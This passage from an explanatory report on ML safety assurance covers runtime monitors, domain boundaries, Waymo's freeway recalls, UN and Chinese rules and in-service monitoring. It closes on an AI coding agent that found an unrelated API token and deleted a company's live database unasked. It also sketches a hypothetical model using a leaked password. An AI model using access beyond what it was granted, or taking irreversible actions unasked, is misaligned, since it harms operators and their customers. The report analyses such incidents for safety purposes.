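| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors catch 48 per cent of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that they complement each other. But the monitors also reject 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41 per cent of the errors. The pilots would get far fewer answers, and those would be only slightly more reliable.

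The comparison slightly understates how well the ODD monitor works, because that monitor is supposed to reject an aircraft outside the landing cone even when the model finds the runway. The out-of-distribution monitor's result is harder to justify. Even if its limits cut off 1 per cent at both ends of all four properties, it should reject no more than about 8 per cent of images like those in the training set, but it rejected 19 per cent. The training images showed only 22 runways, which may have given it too narrow a range of normal landings.

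In a further test, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, glare and noise to the images, at three strengths each. In the heaviest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor let through errors on only 1.2 per cent of images, but it did so by rejecting 95 per cent of all images, including many on which the model was right. With a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, the model's error rate rose to 39 per cent, yet the monitor rejected about as many images as it had without the blur.

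The box monitor did worst in heavy noise, where it caught errors on 4.7 per cent of images and missed them on 77 per cent. It examines the model's detections, so it may have had nothing to examine when the model detected no runway. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that monitors rejecting so many good images are not ready for safety-critical use.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor can be much more accurate than these and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is outside the domain, and that a monitor detects 95 per cent of those frames and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 frames:

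- 100 frames are outside the domain, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 frames are inside, and it flags 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are correct. At 30 frames a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every three or four seconds on average. Drivers would soon ignore the alarms, and a vehicle that stopped for each one would make very little progress.

Waiting for several alarms in a row is only a partial remedy, because false alarms come in runs, as missed signs do. A dirty lens, for example, stays dirty from one frame to the next. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million frames, and more than 99 per cent of confirmed alarms would be right. But if half of the false alarms lasted long enough to pass the three-frame rule, and all the true ones did, still only 16 per cent of confirmed alarms would be right.

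A second source of information helps more if it fails for different reasons from the first. For example, dirt on the camera's lens does not affect a roadside visibility sensor. A weather forecast can also help, because it changes the base rate one should assume. In a storm that puts 1 frame in 10 outside the domain, 91 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are correct.

The response can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If 9 per cent of alarms are true, there are about ten false alarms for every true one, so a response is worth making if ignoring a true alarm would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding to a false one. Slowing down by 5 mph easily passes that test, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not, because another vehicle could hit the car from behind. The shuttle could therefore slow down at the first alarm, check its other sensors, and stop only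 if they confirm the alarm.

### Recognising the boundary

Stage 7 of SACE, the assurance method described earlier, covers operation outside the domain. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to consider four cases of boundary recognition and to check each for errors of timing, accuracy and hysteresis. Hysteresis here means how long the system keeps a conclusion after conditions change. The examples below use the shuttle, whose ODD requires visibility of at least 200 metres.

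| Case | Example of a dangerous error |
|---|---|
| Approaching the boundary from inside | Timing: it recognises the thickening fog too late to reach the next stop |
| Crossing the boundary | Accuracy: it measures 250 metres when visibility is 150 |
| Approaching the boundary from outside | Timing: it treats the fog as gone while visibility is still 180 metres |
| Re-entering the domain | Hysteresis: it sets off in every brief gap in the fog and keeps stopping in traffic |

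Some boundaries have no sensor of their own, so developers use a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that detects heavy rain from the speed of its automatic wipers. The wipers switch to their fast setting before rain reaches the ODD's limit, so the car reacts early. This is a sensible proxy, although spray from a lorry could trigger the fast setting when it isn't raining.

Developers also simplify boundaries. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, a drone may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but its software uses a single wind limit of 12 km/h. This limit is safe only if winds below 12 km/h never gust above 20 km/h, and someone would have to check that against weather records.

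A margin has to cover the sensor's error and any change that occurs before the vehicle has finished responding. For the shuttle's rain limit of 7.6 mm an hour, with invented figures:

working limit = 7.6 − sensor error − rate of increase × (measuring time + response time)

If the gauge can be wrong by 0.6 mm an hour, the rain can intensify by 1 mm an hour each minute, the measurement takes one minute and the shuttle needs two minutes to stop, then the working limit is 7.6 − 0.6 − 1 × 3 = 4.0 mm an hour. To prevent repeated stopping and starting, the developers could let the shuttle resume only after ten minutes below 3 mm an hour. Under these rules, the service would sometimes stop in rain it could have handled.

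Hawkins and colleagues then use a model with four states:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on | State 1: normal operation | State 2: higher risk |
| Autonomy off | State 3: a person is in control | State 4: a person is in control |

Developers list every possible move between states and work out how each could be unsafe. A move from state 1 to state 2 may be unavoidable, as when a flash flood reaches a car, but it should be brief. Autonomy should never switch on outside the domain, so a move from state 3 or 4 to state 2 means something has malfunctioned. A ship that navigates itself only in wide channels, for example, might repeatedly hand control to the crew on a seaway of varying width, sometimes before they are ready.

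Their table lists a move from state 2 to state 4 as safe because it ends autonomous operation outside the domain. This seems too optimistic, because a person who takes over during a flood has less time and a harder task than one who takes over before it. Developers should therefore analyse that move with particular care.

### Switching to a trusted controller

No monitor will catch every wrong answer, so engineers can also limit what a vehicle does with the answers it gets, an approach called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller, which may include a neural network, does the normal driving. A much simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, only has to keep the vehicle safe. A decision module switches from the complex controller to the simple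 one when necessary.

The switch has to come while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Let *R* be the set of states from which it can do so. The module leaves the complex controller in charge only if every state the vehicle could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller does, is in *R*. For a shuttle approaching a stationary obstacle, the condition is

*d* > *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / (2*b*)

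Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *τ* the time until the next check and any switch take effect, *a* the greatest acceleration the complex controller can command, and *b* the braking deceleration of the simple one. The first two terms are the distance the shuttle could cover before the switch, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), with *τ* at 0.5 seconds, *a* at 1 metre per second squared and *b* at 4 metres per second squared, the limit is about 23 metres. A module that waited until the obstacle was 10 metres away would switch before the collision but too late to prevent it. Even if the simple controller braked perfectly, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 15 mph.

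Switching much too early is also a problem, because the simple controller would then do most of the driving. The system that prevents US Air Force F-16 fighters from flying into the ground balances the risks of switching too early and too late. It repeatedly calculates an escape manoeuvre and takes control from the pilot only when there is almost no room left to perform it.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. On ice, the shuttle might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need about 74 metres to stop. A module that still assumed 23 metres would always switch too late, so runtime assurance depends on an ODD monitor that can detect ice. The module also needs the obstacle's position. If it relies on the same camera as the complex controller and that camera fails to detect a person, the module will not switch at all, which is a good reason to give it a different sensor.

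### Stopping, returning or handing over

A simple controller is useful only if it has something safe to do. For a road vehicle, that is usually stopping. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. How much the risk falls depends on where the vehicle stops, since a bus stop is safer than the middle lane of a motorway. Stopping is not enough for a drone, because it can hover only until its battery runs out, and landing where it is may destroy it if the wind has blown it out to sea.

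Returning to the domain is better when the vehicle can control the condition it has violated. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep and can rise again. A car cannot control the rain, but it may be able to leave a flooded road.

A system can detect a dangerous condition and still lack an adequate fallback. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, a fault that a better flood detector would not have fixed. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April.

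Handing over to a person can help in situations that the designers did not foresee, but evidence suggests that the person may be slow to regain control. Hawkins and colleagues cite around 35 seconds for a driver to regain stable steering control of an automated car. At 70 mph, the car covers about 1.1 kilometres in that time. The figure matches a 2014 driving-simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, in which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds whether or not the handover came at a predictable moment.

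Drivers can put their hands on the wheel or press the brake in much less than 35 seconds, so 35 seconds is not the minimum warning for every emergency. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. With such a wide range, a warning that suits the average driver leaves slower drivers without enough time. A driver who has just taken hold of the wheel is also not yet driving normally, and designers who count the handover as complete at that point will overestimate its safety.

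Hawkins and colleagues describe several other difficulties. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. They lose skill through lack of practice, and then have to take over when conditions are hardest. They may also misunderstand what the system is doing and override it when it is behaving safely, or be unsure whether they or the system are in control. A vehicle that hands over control therefore needs another fallback, such as a controlled stop, in case nobody responds. A remote operator has the same problems and may also lose the connection.

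### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly had to recognise the edge of their domain in 2026, when construction crews closed freeway lanes. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the taxis used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to help the cars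 recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and give cars more remote help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The update did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the later recall documents in reporting eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes three cars entering an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. These are probably the three incidents of 9 November, although the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Route 101 entry to 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass police who were holding back traffic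 and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

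The public record explains the spring incidents better than the autumn ones. In the July filing, Waymo wrote that the cars in the May entries had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. A car that does not recognise the zone needs a better monitor, but a better monitor would not help a car that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid something else, because that fault is in how the car chooses between dangers. Waymo's "and/or" wording leaves open how many cars had each fault. For the autumn incidents, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving there in unusual circumstances, but the statement does not explain why.

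The counts also don't show whether the June update helped. There were at least 13 entries in April and May and 11 incidents in October and November, but nobody can compare the rates without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period. Several entries happened on the same day. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so an operator that detects the first entry quickly could route the rest of the fleet around that closure.

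Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents. Even if the incidents were independent, that record would be compatible with a true rate of almost one collision in every four entries. The regulator was concerned about the workers and equipment in the zones. Waymo's low injury rate on other roads does not address that concern, because the published comparison leaves out freeways.

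The other November recall concerns people directing traffic at junctions. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer blocked. This looks like a hysteresis error, in which the car dropped the instruction too soon after losing sight of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

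At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a way to stop its cars entering closed lanes. In the meantime it has taken freeways out of the cars' domain, which is the most reliable fallback but also ends service there. KQED reports that California's ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. By the formula for trials without a failure, Waymo's cars would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures, without entering any, to show with 95 per cent confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. While the cars are off the freeways, nearly all of those encounters would have to take place in simulation or on a test track.

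## Approval, monitoring in service and controlled change

In most countries, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval to sell a self-driving vehicle. The authority judges the vehicle on evidence gathered before release, and that evidence goes out of date as roads, software and service areas change. The United Nations (UN) rules of June 2026 cover both the approval and what happens afterwards.

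### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes five main duties for the manufacturer:

- Safety management system: procedures for managing safety from development until after release, with regular internal and external audits.
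- Test environments: results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible.
- Safety case: a demonstration that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its ODD.
- Data recording: an on-board recorder that stores safety-related data in a standard format and protects them from tampering.
- Reports from service: processes for monitoring the vehicles, investigating what goes wrong and telling the authorities.

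The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests if it doubts the evidence. One requirement for an automated driving system (ADS) is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but the rules give the authority no numerical limit on how often a failure would be acceptable. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues UN vehicle documents, includes a session report in which Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

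UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. There is no crash rate for competent drivers to compare against, so an authority has to rely on simulated comparisons and its own judgment.

### Type approval and self-certification

The European Union (EU) uses type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator can later investigate and seek a recall. Those standards cover matters such as brakes and crash protection but not how an automated system drives, so manufacturers have no federal driving standard to certify against.

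The global regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law, and to notify the UN forum if it cannot. Neither text therefore changes national law everywhere at once.

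Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and countries then have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so the regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

National adoption varies:

- The EU already has its own rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it amended in March 2026.
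- Britain still has to write detailed regulations under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*.
- The United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, in Sidley's view. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and work zones among the possible chapters. The comment period runs until at least July 2027.
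- China has gone furthest in turning the global text into binding national requirements.

China published its mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes three layers of checks in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety file, and confirmatory tests by a third party in simulation, on a track and on the road.

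A draft revision of China's traffic law would also give the ODD direct legal force. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, manufacturers would have to ensure that nobody can switch on automated driving outside its design conditions. They would answer for traffic violations committed while it was on, unless they could prove that the system was not responsible. The draft has had only its first reading.

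### Aviation's unfinished rules

Aviation authorities have long approved aircraft designs before the aircraft fly, but their rules for machine learning are less advanced than those for cars. In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal.

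Manufacturers also need a technical standard that explains how to produce the evidence. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International, are jointly writing one, numbered ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) are not due until June 2027, so even if the standard is published on time, its first users will have little official help in applying it.

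EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain, and how much it asks for depends on the risk. For example, a tool whose output somebody fully and independently checks may not need formal qualification. The main difference from the UN driving rules is that aviation often starts from a number, as Pai's analysis did, whereas a car manufacturer has to persuade an authority that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable".

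### Safety cases or fixed tests

A fixed test appeals to regulators because any competent laboratory could repeat it, and a manufacturer that failed would find it hard to dispute the result. For example, a rule might require a car travelling at 30 mph in daylight to stop, in all of 20 runs, for a dummy that steps out in front of it.

However, twenty passes in a row on such a test give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate in that one situation is below about 14 per cent. Covering the whole domain this way would take far more trials than any regulation is likely to demand. Manufacturers can also tune their cars to pass a published test. A safety case can deal with rare conditions, unusual designs and hazards that the regulator did not foresee.

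The Nimrod review found that a safety case is only as good as the people who check it. Mutual recognition adds to the problem, because a weak authority's approval can put cars on other countries' roads. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities apply to countries that receive an approval from elsewhere, and Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting it.

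The new rules also have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a British paper from September 2026 found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Separately, Japan has warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an end-to-end driving network's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Both problems make it harder to write a convincing safety case.

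China's combination of a safety file and confirmatory tests seems the better model. The tests set a minimum that does not depend on how well a company argues, and the file covers what the tests leave out. Testers can make it harder to tune a system to the tests by choosing the exact speeds and positions at random on the day. Neither method can find every hazard before release. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

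### Monitoring in service as a loop

In-service monitoring is meant to find hazards that approval missed. The operator measures something related to safety, investigates when it crosses a threshold, corrects the cause and revises the safety case. The revised case then determines what to measure next.

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses, appear earlier and much more often. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study that tested two leading indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on recordings of American drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of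 normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

These results come from human drivers and may not transfer to automated ones. A computer could follow other cars closely and still seldom hit them if it reacts faster than a person. Another system might keep generous distances but fail to detect cyclists.

To illustrate a threshold with invented figures, suppose a fleet of the driverless shuttles drives 10,000 km a week. The operator divides the gap to another road user by the closing speed and records a "close approach" whenever the result is below 1.5 seconds. A shuttle 9 metres from a cyclist and closing at 6 metres per second is exactly at the limit. The fleet normally has 8 close approaches a week, and the safety case assumes that one in 400 leads to an injury, or about one injury a year. An operator who relied on injuries alone could take years to notice that the danger had doubled.

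The weekly count of close approaches varies by chance. If they are independent and average 8 a week, 16 or more will occur in about 0.8 per cent of weeks, so an alarm set at 16 will go off falsely about once every two years. If the true average doubles to 16, the alarm has a 78 per cent chance of going off within two weeks. If it rises only to 12, the alarm will take on average more than six weeks to go off.

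A running total, known as a CUSUM, detects the smaller rise sooner:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's count − 10)

The operator investigates when the total reaches 8. With weekly counts of 9, 13, 11 and 14, the total is 0, 3, 4 and then 8, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week even though every count is below the weekly limit of 16. On average, this method detects a rise from 8 to 12 in about four and a half weeks, with about as many false alarms as the weekly limit produces.

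Suppose the recorders then show that most of the extra close approaches happened at one stop, where a new advertising panel hides people waiting to cross. The operator can slow the shuttles there the same day and ask the council to move the panel. The developers add the hazard of hidden pedestrians at stops to their analysis, test how the software handles it and look for similar panels elsewhere on the route. They also need to ask why the first analysis missed the hazard, since it may have missed others for the same reason.

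The weakest part of this scheme is the assumption that one close approach in 400 leads to an injury. A software update could reduce the number of close approaches by making the shuttle brake earlier for cars, while making it slightly worse at detecting children. With about one injury a year, the operator would need a long time to confirm the ratio, so it should track several indicators and examine each serious close approach.

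Regulators also have to decide what manufacturers report. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists "critical and significant occurrences". Whether an occurrence is critical can depend on the change in speed during a crash, but the UN regulation on data recorders for heavy vehicles gives no representative figure for that change. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal that would let manufacturers of buses and heavier goods vehicles set their own threshold, so two manufacturers could report different numbers of critical occurrences from identical fleets.

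The Commission also proposes, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that manufacturers analyse every occurrence but need not make a correction each time. This is reasonable, because a hurried correction can create a new hazard. But it also allows a manufacturer to close an awkward investigation without changing anything, so auditors should examine the reasons for not acting as carefully as they examine the corrections.

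### Detecting drift

A system can become less safe when nobody has changed it. The word "drift" covers several causes, and they need different checks.

The mix of conditions may change. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 0.1 per cent of people in daylight, 0.3 per cent at dusk and 1 per cent after dark, and the operator adds evening services.

| Light | Share of encounters in the safety case | Share this month | Miss rate |
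|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 55% | 0.1% |
| Dusk | 20% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Dark | 10% | 20% | 1% |

The expected miss rate rises from 0.23 to 0.33 per cent, an increase of more than 40 per cent, although the detector is no worse in any kind of light. A common measure of such a shift is the population stability index:

PSI = the sum over all classes of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

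The index here is about 0.12. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift. But the index does not measure whether a shift is dangerous. A move from dusk to daylight could produce the same value and make the service safer, so engineers should also recalculate the miss rate.

The data can drift even when operating conditions stay the same. For example, a camera's images lose contrast if its lens slowly clouds over. To detect this, the operator can compare each camera with the others in the fleet, or film the same fixed sign every morning and plot how sharp it appears.

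A change in the correct response to a familiar input is the hardest kind to detect. If the council starts using a familiar road marking for a new type of crossing, the shuttle should respond differently, but an out-of-distribution monitor will not flag the images because it only compares inputs. People have to label a random sample of recent images, and someone has to tell the operator when the rules change. In its paper, EASA asks how a developer will detect data drift, declining performance and misuse after release, but leaves the choice of method to the developer.

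### Changes that reopen the safety case

Deliberate changes are easier to manage because the developers know about them. They then have to work out which evidence still applies.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All results from the old model | Tests in every condition, including those where the old model did well |
| New camera or computer | Results that depend on image quality, speed or rounding | Tests on the new hardware; monitor thresholds |
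| New town with the same laws | How often each condition occurs; the list of local features | Comparison of the new routes with the ODD |
| New country | Rules, signs and local driving habits | Hazard analysis, requirements, data and tests |
| Wider domain | Nothing covers the added conditions | Every stage for the new conditions and their combinations with the old |

A retrained model can be better on average and still be worse in conditions that matter for safety. Suppose the old detector misses 200 of 10,000 test signs and the new one misses 150. The new model may have found 110 of the signs that the old one missed, but missed 60 that the old one found. If those 60 are mostly half-hidden signs at dusk, the update has removed a protection that the safety case relied on.

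GlobalAutoRegs summarises a UN paper under which car makers do not let safety systems keep learning on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which needs new verification, validation and assessment, as well as a controlled software update under UN Regulation No. 156. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities should assess the manufacturer's process for managing AI, so that they would not need to repeat the approval for each model update. Manufacturers could then release safety fixes sooner, but an authority that had approved only the process might never see the 60 lost signs.

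Widening the domain requires much more testing because new conditions combine with old ones. Adding a fifth grade of rain to the stop-sign detector's domain creates 432 new combinations. At 59 trials each, they require about 25,500 extra trials.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposal to remove the square brackets, which usually mark unsettled text, from a passage about moving to a new area in the guidance on the UN rules. Under this passage, a new area within the existing ODD might not require a change to the ODD, provided the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. If the area's traffic laws or driving behaviour differ from those for which the manufacturer has demonstrated compliance, the manufacturer must amend the safety case.

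The distinction is sensible. A company that expands street by street should not have to rewrite its safety case each time, because a street with familiar conditions needs little new evidence. Different traffic laws, however, change what counts as correct driving. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City generally forbids it. A car developed elsewhere could recognise every traffic light in the city and still turn illegally.

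The guidance works less well when an ODD names a place. Sidley reports that manufacturers must describe the ODD's geographic limits, and the sample ODD for the shuttle allows only one mapped route of 4 km, so adding any street changes the ODD. A manufacturer that describes only types of road could move to another town without changing its ODD, even though both companies face the same risk of encountering something they forgot to list. The guidance therefore relies mainly on the condition that the manufacturer has considered the new area, and an authority should ask to see the comparison. The guidance is not binding. The working party on automated vehicles adopted it in September 2026 and plans to review a revised version in January 2027.

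### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission for each one.

In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a change control plan with three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making them, including how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

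In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated an earlier version of the idea with software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The protocol might require the retrained model to detect at least 95 per cent of emergencies (an invented figure) overall and in each age group. An update that meets those limits can go ahead. If the retrained model can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance, the manufacturer cannot use the plan to advertise that ability, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm and the FDA has not reviewed that use.

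A plan like this needs protection against models passing by luck. If a manufacturer trains 20 models that are all slightly too weak, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the test, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data for the final candidate.

The method suits changes that developers can foresee, such as retraining on more of the same data. It is much less suitable for a car maker that does not yet know what it will learn from next winter's near misses. Even then, the maker could agree the tests and limits in advance without specifying what would prompt the update.

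### When a supplier replaces the model

The company that runs the invoicing agent described earlier may have much less control over changes than a car or device maker. It rents a large language model from a supplier, who can replace the model while the agent's instructions, tools and written domain stay the same. Suppliers often offer fixed versions as well as a general name that always points to the latest one. Choosing a fixed version delays the change only until the supplier withdraws that version.

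Under the UN paper's approach to retraining, a replacement model would count as a new version and need fresh evidence. The company cannot produce all of that evidence because it usually has no access to the training data or the supplier's full test results. Car makers may face a similar problem if authorities begin to approve driving systems separately from vehicles. According to a British paper on that idea, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements would be hard to divide, information might be withheld, and legal responsibility could be unclear.

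The company can still write its own change plan. Before switching, it could replay 300 old tickets with the new model on a temporary machine and count the forbidden actions the model attempts. If there are none, and the tickets are representative, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. At 200 tickets a week, that still allows for almost two forbidden attempts weekly. The company could also run a small fixed set of tickets every day to help detect changes the supplier makes without notice.

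A more capable model may be more dangerous in the same job. Suppose someone left a password for the live database in an old configuration file. The previous model never found it, so every test ended safely, but the new model finds it and uses it to finish a ticket. The old tests did not reveal the risk because their safe results depended on the previous model's lack of skill. Removing the password from the file protects the database from both models.

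## How agents damage data and software, and how far caution can be trained

Something very similar to the invented example of the forgotten password happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI coding agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use and deleted the company's live database in nine seconds.

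### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, events went as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes.
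2. A credential there did not match, which blocked the task.
3. Without asking anyone, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
4. It looked for a way to do this and found an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to give commands to another, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for other operations too, including deletion.
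5. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system checked the token and carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the live database. Its backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy that PocketOS could then recover was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

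Accounts differ on the date of the deletion. Crane describes a Friday afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry also give that date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

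They also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the past few months of data, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, mentions "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote while Railway was still investigating. The later evidence is better. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing that Railway had recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the customer has all its data back. The permanent loss was therefore probably small or nil, although Crane's post, unlike Railway's article, does not say "all".

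PocketOS was partly lucky to recover its data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website. PocketOS got its data back because Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, which Crane apparently did not know about.

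Crane and Railway disagree about the backups and the token. Crane says the backups disappeared because Railway stored them in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable", but Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups, which suggests that the old command did more than hide them. Crane also complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or project existed, but concedes that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. Neither kind is limited to a single operation such as editing domains, so Crane's complaint is partly right even if he could have chosen a narrower token.

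When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every rule it had been given. Live Science points out that a language model writes such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, although many news stories treated it as a confession. The request to Railway is good evidence of what the agent did, but the explanation is much weaker evidence of why, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an angry question.

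### Four causes

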